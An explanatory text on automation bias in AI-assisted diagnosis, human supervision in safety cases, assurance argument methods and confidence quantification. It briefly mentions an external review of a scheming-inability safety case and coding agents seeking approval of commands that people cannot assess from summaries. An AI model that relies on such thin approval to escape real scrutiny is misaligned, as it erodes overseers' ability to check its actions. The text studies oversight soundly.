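People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three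 altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Experience protects somewhat against wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their initial diagnosis.

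People don't always defer to machines more than to colleagues. In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a human. After a wrong first reading, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. Catching a larger share of errors doesn't make a system safer if the number of errors rises too much.

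### Deciding first and other remedies

Making people decide before they see the AI's advice should at least ensure that they examine the case themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists this kind of intervention, called cognitive forcing, among those that have improved reliance in experiments. Second opinions also helped, but displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect.

People who decide before seeing an AI's answer can still abandon a correct answer afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. These figures don't show whether participants would have done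 even worse if they had seen the feedback first.

A hospital could instead keep the person's first answer and the AI's answer separate, and send disagreements to another reader. This protects independent judgement but takes more staff time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests a milder version, in which radiologists write down their impression of each image before they see the AI's. Those records would also let the hospital measure how often radiologists abandon correct answers after seeing the AI's.

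Another remedy is to give people a separate signal about whether the advice is likely to be right. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT for six fictional patients, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average score on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the average score. The light is useful only when the other models detect the error, and they may be prone to the same errors as ChatGPT.

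### When a safety case can count on a person

A safety case that counts human supervision as a safeguard has to show that the person has enough time to react. SMIRK should act when a collision is less than four seconds away. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, so if SMIRK fails to brake, the driver has at most 2.8 seconds to notice the pedestrian, realise that the car isn't going to stop, and brake hard. A driver who is watching the road might manage this, but one who is looking at a phone might not. If SMIRK brakes for something that isn't there, the driver has no time to intervene, so the safety case can't count driver supervision as a safeguard against that hazard.

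More time helps only if the supervisor can use it to check the system's output against independent information. Drivers can look at the road and radiologists can examine the original image. But Lumbroso points out that several coding agents ask people to approve commands when those people can't realistically assess the consequences in the time available. Someone who sees only the agent's summary can't tell whether it is true, so their approval is weak evidence that the command is safe.

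The case also needs a measurement of how often people similar to the eventual supervisors catch errors when they work with the system as they will in practice. Measuring people who work alone can greatly overestimate how many errors supervisors will catch. In the mammography study, the rate for readers working alone would suggest that the median reader misses 29% of the cancers the tool missed. With the tool, the median reader missed 61% of them.

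The test has to include enough errors. By the reasoning behind the 3/p rule, supervisors would have to catch 29 errors out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. If the system makes one error per 1,000 cases, testers would need about 29,000 ordinary cases to get 29 errors. They can add errors, but invented ones may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own. Frequent errors may also keep supervisors more alert. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes rarer. Forty of the 60 cases in the mammography study had cancer, compared with roughly 0.4% of people in ordinary screening. If the same effect applies to AI errors, supervisors will catch a smaller share of them in practice than in a test where errors are common.

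A catch rate, like other test results, may not carry over to the next version of the system. A safety case also cannot depend on people becoming more careful if the system gets worse. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* fits a simulation to three randomised experiments with a total of 3,502 participants, and finds that reliance rises only modestly with the AI's accuracy. People would therefore rely almost as heavily on a much worse system, which is a sign of unwarranted trust under Jacovi and colleagues' test.

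If developers can't show that supervisors have enough time and independent information, and can't measure how many errors the supervisors catch, the safety case should assume they catch none. The system then has to meet its safety target without them.

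## Judging whether a safety argument is sound

A safety case may draw on tests, development records, proofs, back-up systems and human supervisors. All of that evidence can be accurate and still fail to show that the system is safe. For example, a developer might argue that "the pedestrian detector found 99.5% of pedestrians in the test set, so the braking function is safe." Even if the figure is correct, whether it justifies the conclusion depends on unstated premises. Reviewers need a way to find and test those premises.

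### How engineers draw an argument

Real safety cases are huge, so engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s, rectangles contain claims, circles refer to evidence, and parallelograms explain the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones, such as taking each hazard in turn. Each arrow can be read as "because", and a diamond under a claim means that the claim still needs support. Other symbols hold context and assumptions. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a guide to one drawing tool, describes an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so assumptions are a good place for a sceptic to start.

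Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) draws claims as ovals and puts a box between each claim and its support. The box holds a written explanation of why the support is enough. The one-line detector argument includes no such explanation, so its box would be empty.

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method of building and reviewing safety cases. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, it uses the CAE notation but allows only five kinds of step:

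- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by turning "the braking function is safe" into a limit on how often the car hits someone.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as the road with a test track.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one for each hazard.
- Calculation works out a value in the claim from other values.
- Evidence incorporation links a claim to an observation or measurement.

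A step can also have a side-claim, which states a condition the step depends on. If engineers split a claim into one part per hazard, the side-claim is that they have found all the hazards.

Drawing an argument as a diagram doesn't improve it, because an arrow looks the same whether the reasoning behind it is careful or careless. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) includes "leaps of faith" in its guidance on common structural errors.

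### Validity, soundness and indefeasibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Every white car brakes for pedestrians, and this car is white, so this car brakes for pedestrians" is valid, but its first premise is false, so it gives no reason to trust the car. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, split validity into two checks. They call a case valid if its parts connect, so that every claim leads down to evidence, an assumption or a doubt someone has explicitly accepted. Software can check this. They call it deductively valid if each step also has no gaps, which takes human judgement because software doesn't interpret what the claims mean. Soundness takes even more judgement because nobody can just look up whether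 a premise is true.

A sound argument could still rest on luck. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief, but would abandon it on learning that the clock had stopped. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, would criticize that person for not considering that the clock might be faulty. An argument is indefeasible if its reviewers have searched for objections so thoroughly that they expect no new information to change the decision.

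An argument can be indefeasible even if doubts remain, provided that people know about them, have examined them and have good reason to think they are too minor to matter. Developers and reviewers can also use the standard to decide when they can stop. It is much easier to meet when the main claim depends mostly on a simple back-up than when it depends on a large neural network.

### Should every step be deductive?

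A deductive step guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. An inductive step only makes the conclusion likely. Steps in safety cases are often inductive, and Rushby thinks finished cases should avoid them:

1. Suppose some premises strongly suggest a conclusion but don't guarantee it.
2. Some extra premise would close the gap. If nobody can imagine one, the step is simply a fallacy.
3. If the developers know anything about the extra premise, they should add it to the argument.
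4. If they know nothing about it, they can't say how much doubt the gap creates.

For example, engineers who have dealt with ten hazards might conclude that they have dealt with every hazard, without stating the premise that there are only ten.

Adding that premise gives reviewers a specific claim to question. They can ask how the engineers searched for hazards, how diligently they did it and how well the method has worked before. Nobody can be certain of the premise, so an obvious objection is that adding it only moves the doubt. Rushby accepts that all safety cases are inductive in the strict sense, because nobody is omniscient, but denies that adding the premise is a trick. Deductive steps also let reviewers check a large case one step at a time. If a step has a gap, the reviewer has to decide whether it is harmless or dealt with elsewhere, and may have to read the whole case to find out.

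In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein start from the opposite view, that arguments about real systems are always open to revision. One of their examples is an argument about the keypad of a medical device. It relies on the rule that if engineers have dealt with all the design errors they identified, the design won't cause typing mistakes. The rule fails if the engineers overlooked an error, so Goodenough and colleagues write that exception beside the rule and don't have to claim that the engineers found every error.

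This more honestly reflects what engineers know, but it gives no clear standard for when a step is good enough. Rushby cites Hawkins and colleagues' observation that people tend to add supporting claims "just in case", until the argument becomes long and rambling. Hawkins and colleagues propose putting such claims in a separate argument about confidence. Rushby would rather use the explanation attached to a step to give the reasons for believing it.

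Deductive logic can make a safety case look like a proof even when a single premise, such as "the test covers everything that matters", carries nearly all the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) take a softer position in *Assurance 2.0*, asking for steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They also suggest marking an unfinished step with a side-claim that something is missing.

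The two camps differ less than they seem to, since both want developers to write down what could make a step fail. For learned components, the deductive form has a practical advantage because it forces developers to state and defend the assumption that their test data resemble the real world. It can also handle chance if the claim includes a probability. For example, "The brake fails less than once in 1,000 demands, at 95% confidence" follows from 2,995 demands without a failure if the statistical model applies.

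### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence can be consistent with a claim without doing much to support it. To find out how much it supports the claim, compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, used its logarithm to measure the weight of evidence.

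Suppose 99% of safe systems pass a test, but so do 60% of unsafe ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 0.99/0.60, or 1.65. An assessor who initially thought the system had a 50% chance of being safe would raise that to 62%, and one who started at 10% would move to 15%. The test's value depends as much on how often unsafe systems fail as on how often safe ones pass.

A failure would be much more informative. Only 1% of safe systems fail, compared with 40% of unsafe ones, so a failure divides the odds that the system is safe by 40. The assessor who started at 50% would drop to about 2%.

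If the system passed six such tests, and the results were independent, the odds would rise by a factor of 20, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 95%. But an unsafe system that passes a test once will often pass the same test again. If it always does, five more passes add nothing. The second piece of evidence should be something an unsafe system would be unlikely to produce, even after passing the first test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend following successful tests with a different kind of evidence, such as analysis of the code.

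Reviewers rarely have real figures for how often unsafe systems pass. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend numerical estimates in most cases, but asking how often an unsafe system would pass is useful even without numbers. They give the example of a test oracle, the program or procedure that decides whether each test result is correct. Developers might defend it by pointing out that it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the oracle could still misjudge results under the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence no weight without more information about the changes.

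Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", because mistakes often occur in moving from one to the other. For example, during the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. The useful claim would be about which damage planes could survive, but the measurements covered only planes that had returned. Those planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Abraham Wald reasoned that the engine needed the armour, even though the fuselage had more holes, because planes hit badly in the engine had not come back.

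### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an argument. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three types, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. Tweety is a penguin, so the conclusion is false.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat, so the premise is false.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still too young. The premise is true, but it no longer supports the conclusion.

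Usage varies. Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for any case where the evidence is inadequate, and Rushby doesn't find the classification very helpful. It is still useful in practice because each type calls for a different response. A genuine counterexample requires a change to the system or the claim. Bad evidence has to be checked or replaced, and a weak inference needs another premise or a different kind of evidence.

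In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater makes the claim it affects "unsupported". The claim may still be true, since a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. Developers can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as a residual risk and explain why it is tolerable.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all fine. A reviewer objects that they may be fine now but fail soon. The objection is reasonable, so the electrician has to change the argument and specify in the claim how long the light will last. Showing that the bulb is a long-life LED removes the doubt about the bulb, but not about the switch or the wiring.

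Recording defeaters, including false alarms, saves later reviewers from raising them again. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) finds that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and proposes a standard form for recording them.

Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case out of defeaters. Engineers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a theory by ruling out the ways it might be false. On this view, a successful test counts as evidence only once someone has said which doubt it removes. According to BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the approach also counters people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they set out to show, so the company asks its engineers to argue that the system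 is unsafe.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim as the number of doubts eliminated out of the total listed. In the keypad example, they list six reasons to doubt that the markings are clear and treat four as eliminated, which gives a score of "four out of six". The two remaining doubts are that the people in the trials may not have been typical and that they may have used the keypad in untypical conditions. Goodenough and colleagues call the score a Baconian probability and stress that it has little or nothing to do with the ordinary probability that the claim is true. A developer could raise this score by adding trivial doubts that are easy to dismiss. Goodenough and colleagues say that the total is less interesting than the doubts that remain, and a reviewer should read those.

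Eliminative argumentation still has the problem of completeness. Refuting every listed reason why a car might be unsafe doesn't show that the car is safe unless the list is complete. Rushby adds the same premise to arguments about hazards.

### The detector argument, taken apart

Suppose the test set in the one-line argument contains 20,000 images, each with one labelled pedestrian. The detector found 19,900 of the pedestrians, or 99.5%, and missed 100. Several facts about the test could make those 100 misses much more worrying than they look.

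The images could be correlated. If they are frames from videos of 200 people, with 100 frames each, all the misses could be of one person whom the detector never spotted. Even if it had spotted all 200 people in time, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about one person in 67. This is an undercutting defeater, because the count of images is correct but doesn't support a conclusion about people.

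The scenes could also be unrepresentative, which is another undercutting defeater. Suppose only 400 of the images were taken in the dark, and the detector missed a quarter of those and none of the others. If a quarter of the pedestrians the car meets are in the dark, the detector will find only about 94% of pedestrians on the road.

Label errors would undermine the evidence itself. If the labellers overlooked 100 pedestrians in deep shadow and the detector missed them too, it actually missed 200 out of 20,100, so the true miss rate is nearly twice the reported one. The test could also have counted a correct detection as a mistake if the labellers had overlooked that pedestrian.

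Another undercutting defeater is that the metric counts all misses equally. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop. Missing somebody at 100 metres does no harm if the detector finds them by 70, but if it doesn't find them until they are 20 metres away, the car will hit them. If only 2,000 of the images show people within 50 metres, and all 100 misses are among them, the miss rate at those distances is 5%.

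The manufacturer could also have changed the camera since the test. The results would still be true of the old car, but they might not apply to the one people are now buying. In their keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues treat the equivalent problem, a review of an outdated design, as an undermining defeater.

None of these defeaters proves that the braking function is unsafe. A rebutting defeater would, for example if the car repeatedly hit a dummy in reflective strips, as the Honda and the Mazda did in the IIHS tests. No further analysis of the images could then justify concluding that the function is safe.

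The argument also leaves out what happens after detection. The brakes might respond too late, and a detector can find nearly every pedestrian by raising so many false alarms that the car brakes constantly.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list many similar defeaters for sensors that use machine learning, along with possible remedies, in a set of templates for safety arguments. If the data is unrepresentative, they suggest adding more, justifying how it was collected and comparing how features are distributed. If the metrics don't measure safety, they suggest linking them to the hazard analysis. They also note that performance metrics are hard to compare and combine, but the only remedy they offer is further research.

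Each defeater describes a way for an unsafe car to score 99.5%. The score would therefore not be very surprising even if the car were unsafe, so its likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

### Repairing the argument

The first repair is to define "safe." The developers could claim that on dry, lit streets, at speeds up to 50 km/h, the car hits a pedestrian in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters where the pedestrian enters its path with enough room for it to stop. They would need a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the car rarely brakes for no reason.

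They could then test the whole car instead of the detector. Suppose they survey how people cross the streets where the car will operate, draw 3,000 encounters at random from the results, and re-create each one on a track with a dummy. If the car never hits the dummy, the 3/p rule supports the claim at 95% confidence.

The evidence has to be 3,000 runs in a row without a collision, and the developers can't have left any runs out. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, nearly any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way don't count. If the car hits a dummy in reflective strips on run 800 and the developers fix the fault, they have a different system and must start the count again.

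This evidence distinguishes safer cars from more dangerous ones much better than the image score does. A car that hit somebody at least once per 1,000 encounters on average would have at most a 5% chance of completing all the runs without a collision. A car that did so once per 10,000 encounters would have a 74% chance. A collision-free result would therefore be at least 15 times as likely with the safer car, if the runs are independent and representative.

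| Original doubt | Repair | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated frames | Count each encounter once | Runs on the same day share the same weather and light |
| Unrepresentative scenes | Draw encounters from a survey and limit where the car may operate | The survey may have missed unusual pedestrians |
| Label errors | Use a contact sensor on the dummy to record collisions | The sensor may miss a light touch |
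| A metric that treats all misses alike | Count collisions instead of missed images | A slow collision counts the same as a fast one |
| A changed camera | Test the car that is on sale, and repeat the test after any relevant change | Cameras get dirty and age |

The most serious remaining doubt, introduced by the repair, is that the detector may recognise dummies more easily than real people. The developers could compare its performance on images of dummies and of real pedestrians in similar scenes, but this would bring back some of the problems with image tests. Rare groups are another weak point, because even 3,000 random encounters will include few people from them.

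Somebody also has to decide whether one collision in 1,000 encounters is acceptable. It may be acceptable for emergency braking, because an attentive driver can still stop the car when the system fails. That reason holds only if drivers don't become less attentive, and it wouldn't apply to a car without a driver.

The repaired argument may be sound, but it is hardly indefeasible. New information could overturn it, such as a series of crashes involving people who use wheelchairs, if the survey recorded none. Developers can respond by narrowing the claim further, collecting more evidence or listing the doubt as a residual risk, but describing the test in more detail won't remove the doubt.

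### Questions for a reviewer

Developers are poorly placed to find flaws in their own arguments. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how one outside team worked. The team first checked the structure of the argument and the definitions of its terms. Two members then examined the logic of every element, each taking a separate branch, and criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and missing justifications for some steps, all of which a reviewer can detect without running tests.

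Anyone reviewing a safety argument, with or without a diagram, can ask:

1. What exactly does the main claim promise, about which version of the system, and under what conditions?
2. Does every branch end in evidence, a stated assumption or a doubt that a named person has accepted?
3. If all the premises were true, could the conclusion still be false? What premise would close the gap, and is there any evidence for it?
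4. What did people actually measure, and how does it relate to the harm that the argument is about?
5. How often would an unsafe system produce the same evidence?
6. How many independent cases does the main figure rest on, and who chose them?
7. Did anyone leave out failures, discard test runs or change the system after testing it?
8. Do separate pieces of evidence share a weakness, such as the same data set or the same simulator?
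9. Who looked for counterexamples, how hard did they look, and did they have any reason to hope they would find none?
10. Which doubts remain, and why are they tolerable for the people who would be harmed?
11. What new information would change the decision, and who would notice it?

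## Putting a number on confidence in the argument

A safety case can pass careful review and still leave a little doubt about each of its claims. Whoever decides whether to deploy the system needs to know how much doubt that adds up to. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this. Most start from people's confidence in each piece of evidence and work up through the argument to the main claim.

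### Confidence is not a failure rate

If such a calculation gives a confidence of 0.93 in a safety claim, the probability that the claim is false is 0.07. If the claim is that a brake fails at most once in 1,000 demands, there is a 7% chance that it fails more often, perhaps slightly more often, perhaps far more. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) describes somebody who hears the 0.93 figure and wrongly concludes that the system has a 0.07 probability of failing.

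Assessors can often gain confidence by weakening the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets level 3 of a four-level safety scale. With some extra modelling, the assessor might be 99% confident that it is better than level 2, which is less demanding.

A decision-maker needs both numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them as follows:

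overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system fails once in a million demands, and thinks it would fail once in 1,000 if the argument for that figure were wrong. The overall chance of failure per demand is then about 51 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Strengthening the claim to one failure in a billion would only lower the total to about 50 in a million.

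### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Suppose a safety case claims that a car stops for pedestrians in its path. This requires three other claims to be true:

- the brakes are powerful enough (90% confidence)
- the software orders braking whenever the detector reports a pedestrian (85%)
- the detector finds pedestrians in time (80%)

The product rule multiplies the three figures, which gives 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 61.2%. This is correct if the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change anyone's confidence in the others.

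The sum-of-doubts rule instead adds up the doubts, which are 10%, 15% and 20%. The total is 45%, so confidence in the main claim is at least 55%. This holds no matter how the claims are related, because the chance that at least one of them is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. In a larger case, assessors repeat the calculation at each step up to the main claim.

### Seven components of a cyber-misuse case

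Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. The case argues that the model can't give serious help to cyberattackers. Nobody can test a model on types of attack that don't exist yet, so the case relies partly on spotting new ones after release. The part they studied claims that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three claims:

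- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day
- staff update the safety case within five days of detection
- the model goes offline within one day of the safety case failing

Each of the three claims has its own evidence and side-claim. Another side-claim covers the step that combines them, which makes seven components. With made-up but fairly ordinary confidence levels, mostly between 70% and 90%, the product rule gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The other rule gave zero because the doubts added up to more than 100%.

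Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each component would need for the total to reach 95%, if all seven were equal:

- Sum of doubts: seven equal doubts must add up to 5%, so each can be at most 5% / 7 = 0.71%. Each component needs 99.29%.
- Product: p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7), or 99.27%.

They consider about 99.3% confidence extremely difficult to achieve for any of these claims, and the seven components are only a small part of the whole case. By the same arithmetic, a case with 350 components would need about 99.985% confidence in each. It is hard to imagine an expert who could reliably distinguish 99.985% from 99.9%.

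Both calculations assume conjunction, meaning that the main claim needs every component to be true, so adding any uncertain component lowers the total. Developers who write down a previously unstated assumption therefore get a lower score, even though they have improved the argument. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 can adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce.

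The product rule also assumes that the claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt this, because the same budget and people may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If so, the claims will tend to be true or false together, and the chance that all are true is higher than the product. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the later claims already assume the earlier ones are true, since staff can only update the safety case once they have detected an attack. If the assessors estimated each probability on that assumption, multiplying them gives the correct chance that all the claims are true.

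### Separate lines of support

The arithmetic changes when either of two arguments would be enough alone, because the conclusion loses its support only if both are wrong. Assessors therefore multiply the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. If testing gives 95% confidence and automated analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

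That requires the two methods to be independent. In the example, the assessor is only 90% confident that they are, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by this figure too, which gives 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone gives 95%. If the methods turn out to overlap, the testing still gives 95%, so the overall confidence would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Suppose the developer in the cyber example had a second way to support the seven-day claim, such as an outside body with its own monitoring and the power to shut the model down. We could then accept 22% doubt in each line of argument, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. If each line had seven components, every component would need about 96.4% confidence instead of 99.3%. This is much more realistic, but a 5% chance of a flaw that undermines both lines would use up the whole allowance for doubt.

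Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. They now choose a rule for each step according to how its claims support the conclusion. The choice matters enormously, even with the same three confidence levels:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may be related in any way | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
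| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| They cover separate, equally important situations | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 85% |
| Any one is enough, and they are independent | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

Averaging makes sense if only one of the situations will arise, for instance if the next journey will be by day, at dusk or at night. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest it for arguments that take hazards or components one at a time. That is harder to justify, because a bad detector can make a car unsafe even if its brakes are good.

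### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent claims that are related in more complicated ways. It is a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts affect the probability of others. Assessors supply a table of probabilities for each fact, and software uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the rest.

In the braking example, suppose that the evidence for all three claims comes from one simulator, and that the assessor is 80% confident that the simulator is realistic. The assessor might fill in the network like this:

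| Claim | If the simulator is realistic | If it is not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Software | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| Detector | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| All three | 85.7% | 6.3% | 69.9% |

Confidence in each claim is the same as before, but confidence that all three are true is now 70% instead of 61%, because they depend on the same simulator. The network also shows that the simulator is what to investigate next, since checking it would move that figure to either 86% or 6%.

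Bloomfield and Rushby built a network for a program that has passed its tests. With their invented figures, an incorrect program had a 33% chance of passing, largely because the procedure for judging the test results was unreliable. Requiring a specification that is easy to test against cut this to 13%. They stress that nobody can derive such a network automatically from a safety argument, because the argument doesn't show what its claims have in common, such as a shared simulator, and a person has to identify that first.

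### Leaving some belief uncommitted

In ordinary probability, 80% confidence that the detector is good enough means a 20% belief that it isn't, even if the assessor's doubt comes only from a lack of data. Dempster-Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An assessor could assign 80% of their belief to the detector being good enough and 10% to it not being good enough, and leave the other 10% uncommitted.

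Suppose the assessor has no evidence against the other two claims, so all their doubt about those claims is uncommitted. If the sources are independent, belief that all three claims are true is again 61.2%. Belief that at least one is false is only 10%, and the remaining 28.8% is uncommitted. A manager can see from this breakdown that more evidence might help a great deal, whereas the 61% figure alone could also describe a system with a known fault.

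The theory has more trouble when several sources bear on the same claim, especially if they conflict. Critics have challenged its original rule for combining them, and researchers have proposed many replacements. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that the details are unsettled.

### Words instead of percentages

Diemert and Weber developed Certus, a small programming language for expressing confidence, partly because experts struggle to express their judgement as precise numbers. Users choose levels such as "low", "high" and "very high". Each level is a fuzzy set, a range with gradual edges. "High" fully covers confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9.

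Users then write a rule for each step of the argument or choose a ready-made one. In the braking example, an assessor might rate the brakes and the software "very high" and the detector "high". A rule that takes the lowest level gives "high" for the whole claim. Certus's averaging rule, which scores the levels from 0 to 6 and rounds the average down, also gives "high".

If the assessor lowers confidence in the detector to "low", the first rule gives "low" but the averaging rule still gives "high", since (5 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4. Averaging is the wrong choice for a car that can't stop for people it hasn't detected. Certus makes the mistake easier to notice because reviewers can read the rule.

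Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Certus reduces this risk by defining its levels, but only for readers who know the definitions.

### How much work it takes

Diemert and Weber have also estimated how long these methods would take. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, model an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, a size based on published cases. They count the decisions a user would have to make and multiply by an assumed time for each:

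| Method | Decisions in an average case | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 |

These figures are estimates based on times that Diemert and Weber chose by intuition, five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine claims. They also assume that default settings are good enough for four steps in five, and call the results rough illustrations. If users had to write out every rule in full, Certus would need over 10,000 decisions, far more than the other two.

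Judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The Dempster-Shafer figure is much higher mainly because that method requires two judgements about each piece of evidence, and the model allows five minutes for each judgement. If the second took one minute, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 17. Certus and the Bayesian method are an hour apart, so their ranking means very little.

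### Can anyone trust the result?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. In one example, a technique based on Dempster-Shafer theory gave the safety claim for a system with 21 hazards a score of 0.801 when the evidence for every hazard was good. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the evidence for one hazard was almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.765, because the evidence for the other 20 outweighed it.

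Next, they merged nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one. The system and the evidence stayed the same, but the score dropped to 0.079. An engineer could therefore, perhaps unintentionally, make a dangerous system look acceptable by dividing its hazards more finely.

A technique based on Bayesian networks had a different problem. When confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

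Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has reliable data for the inputs, and that few of the proposals specify how much confidence is enough to approve a system. They worry that people will trust precise figures more than they should. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger and cite the Challenger disaster. In that case, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

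Their main reply is that Assurance 2.0 requires reviewers to check that an argument is sound before anyone calculates a number. A claim with almost worthless evidence would fail that check, so the calculation would never include it. This deals with the extreme examples but not milder ones. Suppose reviewers accept twenty hazard claims, nineteen with 99% confidence and one with 70%. The average is 97.6%, so anyone who sees only that figure would miss the weak claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 58%.

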